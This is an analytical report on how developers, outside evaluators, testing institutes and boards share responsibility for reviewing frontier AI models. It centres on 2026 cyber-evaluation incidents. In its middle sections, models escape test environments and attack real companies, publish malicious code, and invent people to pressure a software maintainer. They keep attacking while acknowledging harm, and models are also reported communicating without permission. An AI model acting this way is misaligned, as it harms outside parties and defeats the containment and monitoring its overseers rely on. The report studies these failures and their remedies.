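# Assigning responsibility and stating scope limits when several bodies review the same AI system

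## Who reviews a frontier AI model, and how reviewers come to rely on each other

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google DeepMind's Gemini. Developers, the companies that build these models, check them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or acting against the wishes of the people running them. Independent evaluators also run tests or review the developer's safety arguments, government testing institutes run their own tests, and boards and regulators receive some of the results. No common standard yet sets out what each body should cover.

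Several reviewers should catch more faults than one would, but a fault may pass through all of them if each leaves some of the checking to the others. Financial auditors, bank supervisors and environmental inspectors have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies have, and they have developed rules to prevent it. Whether those rules would work for AI depends on who reviews AI systems now and who can act on the findings.

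### The layers of review

The developer's own safety team is the first to test a model and runs most of the tests. Anthropic stated in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, that it had run most of the evaluations in-house. A system card is the document a developer publishes alongside a release, with the model's test results, its safeguards and the reasons for deploying it. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all its public models and some internal ones together and explains why the company thinks the remaining catastrophic risk is acceptable.

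Internal reviewers and executives come next. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, subject experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with deployment. Anthropic has sometimes published the internal criticism. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), a first attempt at this kind of document, came out with an internal review by two colleagues.

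OpenAI similarly has a group of company leaders, called the Safety Advisory Group, that reads the internal reports on a model, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

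Executives at both companies can therefore stop a release. In April 2026, Anthropic's executives decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a large jump in its capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Outside evaluators may become involved before or after a model's release. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, gives three reasons for bringing them in: to confirm that the developer's own tests and reasoning are sound, to test the same safety claim by different methods, and to provide expertise and additional staff. The evaluators produce either a short summary of tests or a full review of the developer's argument.

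A full review can be blunt. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on models automating research and development, where Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. When METR (2026) posted a summary in May, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model under review, had been on the market since February. A review published after a model's release can change the next report or embarrass the company, but it can't delay the release.

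Anthropic has written this order of events into its policy. It sends the Risk Report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board, asks for public comments within 30 days, and says it will try to finish the outside review first. The policy requires a full external review only when a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report covering it is too heavily redacted for a reader to judge the conclusion. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance, has also been able to request one, according to the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company describes the whole practice as an experiment.

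Testing institutes mostly run technical tests. For Claude Opus 5, the UK AI Security Institute ran exercises on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Anthropic reported the results in its system card alongside five evaluations of cyber capability, so readers got the government's findings through the developer's summary. Anthropic's policy gives neither evaluators nor institutes a veto.

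The board and the regulators come last. At Anthropic, the board and the Trust receive the Risk Report promptly after the executives approve it. They must approve it themselves only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for the same two regimes. Neither regime requires a developer to get a licence before release, but Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

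Ordinarily, only the developer's executives can stop a release. Everyone else informs them, criticises them in public, or hears about the decision later. How much the other layers of review help depends on what the executives and the public believe those layers have checked.

### Three ways in which mutual reliance does harm

Mutual reliance means that each reviewer does less, or claims more, because it assumes another reviewer has checked. Some reliance is sensible. The Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a developer's tests in full takes a great deal of time and computing power, and may require infrastructure that the company cannot securely share. Reliance becomes dangerous when the assumption is wrong and no one has written it down. The danger takes three forms: relaxed effort, uncovered risk and shared evidence.

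Relaxed effort is the hardest to see from outside, because a light check looks the same whether the reviewer trusted a colleague or ran out of time, but the conditions for it are easier to see. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, while models near or past one might benefit from independent methods as well. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce evaluators, but the developer's own tests usually establish how far away the threshold is, so a mistake in those tests also reduces the outside checking that might have exposed it. The Forum also insists that outside assessments do not replace internal ones. An evaluator who accepts this will see the developer's safety team as the main line of defence, and the safety team may worry less about a doubtful result because it expects an outside evaluation. Each reviewer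 would therefore have a respectable reason to relax, though this does not prove that any particular reviewer has done so.

A risk can go uncovered even when every reviewer does its own job well. Anthropic found such a gap in 2026. For eleven months, until April of that year, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its contractor platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms, where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could later find the traffic the filters would have flagged without going back to the raw transcripts.

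The February 2026 Risk Report came out while the gap was open. Anthropic later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An automated search of the affected traffic found 1,197 high-risk transcripts, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, the company raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said it was now more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. The Trust had not asked for an external review of the reports by the time The Next Web wrote about them in August.

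Whether an external review would have helped depends on what the reviewers were assigned. Anthropic's policy promises that at least one outside reviewer will see each section of a report under full review, and lets the company divide the sections among reviewers by expertise. This guarantees coverage only of what the report contains. No section dealt with contractors' accounts as a risk, and a reviewer assigned the section on automated research, as METR was in February, would have had little reason to ask about them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for the underlying mistake of treating a test of one component as if it settled the risk of the whole organisation. They want auditors to examine a company's security, hardware and decision-making along with its models, because harm can arise even from a model that the company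 never releases.

Reviewers who share evidence may examine the right risk carefully and still make the same mistake, because they all depend on what the developer gave them. For its March 2026 review of a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft of the internal review of the same report. An evaluator is better off with this material, and METR also used its own measurements. But an outside reviewer who has read the internal reviewer's draft no longer gives a fully independent opinion, and if Anthropic's records had been wrong, both reviews could have repeated the error.

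METR stated in 2024 that it was not the labs' auditor. It later assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, relying primarily on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten business days of access and ran a few tests itself. On one, a constrained contest in AI research and development, the model did markedly better than its predecessors. On two that required more judgement, it stayed below expert level, and METR noted that this weakness matched the impressions of the Anthropic researcher it had interviewed. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

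Anthropic then wrote in the executive summary of its system card that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment of the risk as low. The most important factor in Anthropic's assessment was its staff's experience of using the model. Both the assessment and METR's findings therefore drew on the staff's impressions, which METR had gathered through its interview. METR had also specified that its work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic printed that caveat in a footnote some forty pages after the summary. A reader who stopped at the summary could easily conclude that both organizations had done this verification, when only Anthropic had done it and METR had made a limited review of related evidence.

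Reviewers who share evidence can still disagree. METR rejected the reasoning of the February Risk Report after reading material that Anthropic had supplied. Reviewers who rely on a developer's material can notice when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, but they are much less likely to notice that a record is false or missing. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. In their proposed scale of AI Assurance Levels, the lower levels rely more heavily on what the company says.

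### What each harm does to the numbers

This example, with invented figures, shows how the three harms differ. Three reviewers examine the same model, and a fault gets through only if all three miss it. In the first three rows, the reviewers' misses are also independent, meaning that one reviewer missing a fault makes the next no more likely to miss it.

| Situation | Calculation | Faults missed |
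|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer catches 80% of faults | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.8% |
| Relaxed effort: each catches only 40% | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 21.6% |
| Uncovered risk: each catches 80% of the faults in scope, but 10% of faults lie outside everyone's scope | 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.008) | about 10.7% |
| Shared evidence, extreme case: each catches 80%, but all three miss the same faults | 0.2 | 20% |

When each reviewer's catch rate is halved from 80% to 40%, 27 times as many faults get through, because a fault gets through only if all three reviewers miss it. Adding reviewers would make up for this, but it takes ten who catch 40% to do better than three who catch 80%. When a risk falls outside every reviewer's scope, extra reviewers and extra effort hardly help. Even if all three caught everything in their scope, they would still miss 10% of the faults, and the only fix is for someone to take on the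 missing area. In the last row, the second and third reviewers add nothing to the first, nor would a fourth who read the same file. Real reviewers fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, but nobody has measured where.

### Four remedies

An accountable owner is one person who must answer for a defined safety decision, regardless of who did the underlying work. Naming one addresses relaxed effort, because that person cannot use someone else's checking as an excuse. Limits on who may rely on a review, and for what purpose, also address relaxed effort, because the next reviewer then knows not to do less work on account of the earlier review. Requiring each reviewer to state what they did not examine addresses uncovered risk, because comparing the statements shows which areas nobody covered. Using evaluators whom the developer neither chooses nor pays addresses the problem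 of shared evidence, provided that they also have the right to collect their own evidence.

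## The 2026 security-test incidents and who was responsible for containment

In 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems during tests meant to measure how well they could attack simulated ones. Containment means keeping a model inside its test environment. It involves closing the network connection, checking that it is closed, and watching the run. Because these are concrete tasks, the incidents show fairly directly whether the organisations involved knew who was responsible for each one.

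The tests at Anthropic and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) were capture-the-flag exercises. The tester gives the model a fictional scenario and asks it to retrieve secret information, the flag, from another machine on the network. Testers usually turn off the cyber safeguards, the filters that block hacking in public products, to measure the model's full ability. With the filters off, safety depends on containment and on the model's own restraint.

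### What the models did

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

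All three incidents took place in environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests. Anthropic's prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on a public software registry and then entered a security company's systems. Fifteen outside systems ran the code before the registry took it down. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

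Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task. The July search had missed the transcripts, and staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

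AISI's incident began differently, because AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions against people or organisations outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

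Meta and Google had similar cases. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that Meta's test was online by accident, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Who did which job

The table combines Anthropic's July and September accounts with AISI's Incident Report. "Not stated" marks a question that they leave open.

| Job | Three incidents disclosed in July (Anthropic) | January incident, disclosed in September (Anthropic) | July test (AISI) |
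|---|---|---|---|
| Designed the test | Irregular built it; Anthropic wrote the prompt | Irregular built it; author of the prompt not stated | AISI |
| Configured the network | Irregular's environment; who left the internet open is not stated | Irregular's environment; who left the internet open is not stated | AISI, which opened it on purpose |
| Had to check that the network was sealed | Not stated | Not stated | Does not apply |
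| Switched safeguards off | Anthropic, as standard practice | Anthropic, as standard practice | AISI, as a trusted testing partner |
| Monitored the run | Not stated; no live monitor caught it | Not stated; no live monitor caught it | AISI's general security monitoring, with nothing built to watch the test itself |
| Noticed | Anthropic, 23–24 July, in old transcripts | Anthropic, in August, in old transcripts | AISI's security team, 28 July, from unusual traffic |
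| Told the affected parties | Anthropic, 27 July; by 30 July it had reached two of the three | Anthropic; date not stated | AISI, before it published on 4 August; exact dates not stated |

Most of the gaps are in the columns where two organisations shared the work. Detection was also much slower in those cases. AISI caught the behaviour within about three days of its start and shut everything down within an hour of the alert. Anthropic took until late July to find activity that went back to April, and until August to find the January incident. The two companies Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything themselves.

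The row on safeguards needs qualifying. AISI reported that it had deliberately disabled the developers' filters, but Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as a model that runs without cyber safeguards for approved partners anyway. It is unclear whether anyone at Anthropic considered what would happen when a model without filters also had open internet access.

### What Anthropic and AISI concluded, and what they changed

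In July, Anthropic blamed the test setup and how it was run more than the models. It reasoned that the models had believed they were in a simulation, since they had repeatedly written that they were. Anthropic also said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a decent attitude after an accident but doesn't show how the jobs had been divided.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view of the models. Researchers showed the outputs that Mythos 5 had seen during the incident, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then wrote more often that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often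 as before. It dropped its original plan only when the record included an explicit statement that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of the replays. Anthropic called the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

In its first report, AISI put more weight on its own choices. In a number of runs, errors in the prompts had led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought it necessary.

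Its researchers then studied the model in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They edited the summary Mythos 5 was working from, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. As they added more evidence, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm.

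Both organisations paused their riskiest outside-facing work and changed their rules. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests of unreleased models and described the conditions for restarting them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Partners who test such models with reduced safeguards must now keep the environment off the internet by default, have the model probe it for weaknesses under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. Each prompt must state the scope as an instruction, not as a claim about the environment. A live monitor must end any run that goes outside the scope.

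AISI made similar changes with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour. For one later test, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it avoided the network altogether and had another AI model simulate the outside world, so the model under test could not attack anyone real.

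### Where a check had no owner

The check on Irregular's network is the clearest candidate for a case of mutual reliance. Anthropic's July post described the error both as a misunderstanding between the two companies and as a misconfiguration that neither knew about. If there was a misunderstanding, each company may have thought that the other had closed the connection, which would be mutual reliance. If an engineer just chose the wrong setting, the organisational failure was that nobody tested the result. Anthropic's accounts don't establish which happened.

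It seems likely that nobody was responsible for checking that the test environments were sealed. In August, Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence, and that it had needed, among other things, a process for verifying that a sealed environment was sealed. This suggests that it had no such process. The problem also occurred with four different models between January and July, although a simple attempt to connect to an outside address should have revealed it.

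A shortage of staff doesn't explain this well. Anthropic's security team had led a company-wide effort since early April to strengthen the company's defences, and about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The company later wrote that this effort had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The effort didn't cover the tests that Irregular hosted, and Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

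AISI's case fits the diagnosis much less well, because a single organisation designed the test, opened the network and ran the monitoring, and had no outside partner to rely on for containment. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing, meaning limits on what they could reach. AISI said it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not revisited the decision quickly enough as models improved. Perhaps nobody was assigned to revisit it, or someone was and misjudged the danger. The mistakes in the prompts look like plain error.

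### How much of the fault lay with the models

An open connection made the attacks possible, but the models still chose to attack. Anthropic suggested that its false statement about the internet may have led the models to doubt what they saw. This can't be the whole explanation, because AISI openly gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model targeted outsiders there too.

The models also differed. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack. When researchers replayed the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so a better prompt might well have prevented that incident. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. A reminder of the scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In AISI's experiments, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples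 even though a section of the summary prohibited this. The internal research model stopped of its own accord in July but continued its attack in most replays, so its restraint may have been luck.

Newer models are less willing to take harmful actions, but they still need containment. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

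### Which remedy would have changed the outcome

An accountable owner would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents if they had to test the connection before each evaluation and could stop the run. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. An owner who only signed off on Irregular's assurance would not have prevented them. Making one organisation responsible for the whole test, as lead-reviewer rules do in other fields, might have worked equally well.

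Anthropic's new rules assign only some of the responsibility for containment. The partner must probe the environment and monitor evaluations live. Someone must also verify the network configuration before every evaluation, but the rules don't specify who, and they don't name anyone at Anthropic who must see the result.

A mandatory statement of what nobody had examined could also have helped, with little effort. If Irregular had written that it had not tested whether its machines could reach the internet, anyone who read that alongside the prompt in which Anthropic told the model there was no internet would have seen the problem. Somebody would still have had to compare the two documents, so the statement works best when an owner has to read it. A limit on reliance, telling Anthropic not to treat the environment as sealed, would have had much the same effect.

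An owner for containment is less certain to have prevented the problem at AISI. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. But AISI wanted open access to make the tests realistic, and an owner who agreed in July would have approved it. Live monitoring would have been more likely to help. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the failure common to the incidents.

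Monitoring would have helped Anthropic too, since each of its runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, plenty of time for someone to step in. The design of the monitor matters, though. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but that another set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true.

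Making someone responsible for containment might not have prevented OpenAI's incident. The models escaped an isolated environment through a flaw that nobody knew about, so a careful owner could have checked the configuration, found it correct and let the test begin.

Using a tester independent of the developer would not have contained the models either, because AISI is a government body and Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in AISI's test. Outside scrutiny did help uncover the incidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search, and the January incident was discovered only because Anthropic had to assemble transcripts for METR. Under an initial eight-week agreement, METR can interview Anthropic's staff and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for problems that Anthropic has not already found.

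## Named safety officers at AI developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the clearest example of an accountable owner at a frontier developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version in early December. The policy gives the RSO at least six duties:

1. to propose updates to the policy when needed;
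2. to approve relevant decisions about developing or deploying models, based on the company's risk assessments;
3. to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. to oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources;
5. to receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy;
6. to make judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

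The RSO has power because the RSO must approve decisions and can therefore refuse them. The policy does not specify who appoints or removes the RSO, whom the RSO reports to, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree.

It also doesn't name the holder. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Kaplan seems to have kept it since. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a later piece by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the chief science officer as one of the veto points on big advances in capabilities, along with the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

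### A Risk Report from draft to Board

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a useful example of the approval procedure. It describes the company's models and activities as of 15 July. Anthropic published it on 14 August, 30 days later, which is the longest gap the policy allows.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the draft. They built the argument in the section on misalignment, which roughly means a model working against its makers' intentions, from eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

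Colleagues then look for weaknesses. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which covers sabotage, gives the best public view of how this can work. Anthropic finished the main draft on 20 August and sent it to METR and to its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. Both could read the passages cut from the public version. Anthropic revised the report over several rounds with them, and both endorsed its assessment of the risk while doubting some of the argument and evidence.

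For the August report, Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 review the draft. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. It first noted that a Claude model was judging an assessment of Claude models. It described the section as largely faithful but made three criticisms: one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and Anthropic had cut a very informative incident entirely. Anthropic published the report anyway. It accepted the criticisms as fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

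The draft then goes to CEO Dario Amodei and the RSO, along with the internal feedback and any outside feedback. They make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. According to the Mythos 5 review, senior people disagreed in August about whether to raise the misalignment rating from very low to low. Anthropic raised it, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

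After approving the report, the CEO and RSO must promptly send it to the Board and the Trust, with their decisions and the internal feedback. The directors and trustees can see which objections the two executives overrode, but only after the decision. At least 200 employees also receive the complete text, so many people who know the work could notice a misleading passage.

Outsiders can't see the approval itself in the same way. In the final determination of its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that it believed its continued development passed a cost-benefit test for society. The determination uses "we" throughout and names neither the CEO nor the Responsible Scaling Officer.

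### When the Board and the Trust must approve

The CEO and RSO need the Board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report before going ahead only if a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision. Suppose Anthropic concluded that models like its own posed a high risk across the industry, but wanted to continue because its rivals would release similar models regardless. The report would then have to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It would also have to describe the benefits of continuing and what the company had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

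The February report rated every main category of risk as low or very low, so Anthropic did not need this argument. But the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the absolute risk is high, and a low rating keeps the decision with them. This gives them an awkward incentive to rate the risk as low, though I would not assume bad faith.

 

Anthropic has recognised a similar problem before. Under its old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports this as one of the company's reasons for rewriting the policy.

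### Complaints about the RSO and the annual review

Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can go to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board. The Board gets quarterly updates on all such reports, and the company must tell it promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

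About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside party to review whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could catch lapses like those Anthropic found in its own work in 2024: it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The reviewer could also confirm that the CEO and RSO received the internal feedback before they approved a Risk Report, but judging whether they were right to approve it is outside the reviewer's assignment.

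### Comparable roles at other developers

Other large developers mostly leave the decision to a committee or to unnamed executives. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the CEO or someone the CEO designates makes the final decision on a release, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI accepted a stronger check when it restructured in October 2025. It agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the board's Safety and Security Committee could demand further safeguards or halt a release, even if the release fell within the company's own risk thresholds. Because OpenAI made this commitment to public officials, dropping it would be harder than rewriting a voluntary framework.

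Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 assigns the decision to a governance body. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 leaves it to senior decision-makers. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has risk owners, each responsible for an area such as cyberattacks or loss of control, a role close to that of an accountable owner. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recalls Elon Musk, xAI's founder, saying that the company had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. That arrangement encourages people to rely on each other for safety.

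| Developer (date of framework) | Who decides | Power to block a release | Reporting line | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | CEO and RSO together | RSO must approve relevant decisions | Not specified for the RSO | Board and Trust must also approve when marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | CEO or the CEO's designate | CEO can refuse; Safety Advisory Group can only recommend | Group advises the CEO | Board; its safety committee can halt a release |
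| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Governance body, no named person | Body must find the safety case adequate before launch | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta (February 2025) | Senior decision-makers, no named person | They can withhold a model whose risk remains too high | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI (August 2025) | Risk owners manage each area; final decision-maker not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

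Of the five developers, only Anthropic gives a safety officer a defined share in the final decision. OpenAI has the stronger last-resort check, since its board committee can stop a release regardless of the executives' reasons for it.

### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on internal responsibility. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The safety and security chapter commits companies to defining, at every level of the organisation, who is responsible for managing systemic risk, and to giving those people enough resources. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

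A company can meet the commitment by dividing the work into four jobs. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole process. Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, but must not also run research or product development. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the arrangement works.

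Kaplan's position shows why it matters to separate risk owners from the executive who monitors them. As RSO he approves decisions about models, and as chief science officer he is a senior leader of the company that builds them. He could be a risk owner under the Code, but he would be a doubtful choice to monitor the other owners. The Code doesn't require Anthropic to give the monitoring job to the RSO, so holding both posts is not in itself a breach.

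California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out their safety processes. The developers choose those practices and need not name an officer. They must also give staff who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report concerns, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

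New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act requires developers to publish a framework and lets them choose their internal governance practices.

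These laws largely do not cover the RSO. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. If the RSO neglected a duty that appears only in the voluntary policy, Anthropic would not violate SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), complains that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. If he is right, the RSO's decisions about models that Anthropic uses only internally are governed only by the company's voluntary commitments.

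### How much a named officer fixes

The remedy mostly works for approving a Risk Report. The policy gives that decision to two people, so nobody at Anthropic can reasonably think that METR or a testing institute makes it.

But the officer who owns the policy does not necessarily own every task that safety depends on. Anthropic had an RSO throughout the months when its models broke out of Irregular's test environments, and it is still unclear who had to check the connection. Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company whether anyone had collected the network logs and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He was following up on a letter from August because Anthropic's reply had not addressed whether anyone noticed unusual activity before 23 July.

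An officer also depends on other people to report problems. Casar's letter cites OpenAI's admission that in late May an internal team saw its models communicating without permission, but nobody escalated its significance. Naming a more senior officer would not have helped if the news never reached them.

An owner who receives the information still has to judge it well. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that the February conclusion METR found poorly supported rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the models had become too capable for most of the tests. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms where the biological filters were off. Anthropic deserves credit for publicly correcting its rating in August, but it made the correction as a company, and the policy sets no consequence for a CEO or RSO who approves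 an assessment that turns out to be wrong.

The RSO's financial interest is another difficulty. Outside reviewers are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust's members are financially disinterested too, but the policy has no such rule for the RSO. Kaplan co-founded Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, so he presumably has a great deal to lose from a delayed release. He may also have more to lose than anyone else from a catastrophe that ruins the company. The arrangement depends on which risk matters more to him, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

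The RSO also helps set the standard for his own decisions. He and the CEO propose changes to the policy, which the Board approves in consultation with the Trust. Between the February and August reports, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" a threat actor to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give relevant actors significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

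Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about, and it may well be right. Mowshowitz accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but he expects developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He wants such changes to be much harder to make, especially when a decision is pending. An accountable owner who can help change a threshold is harder to hold to account, even if each change is sensible.

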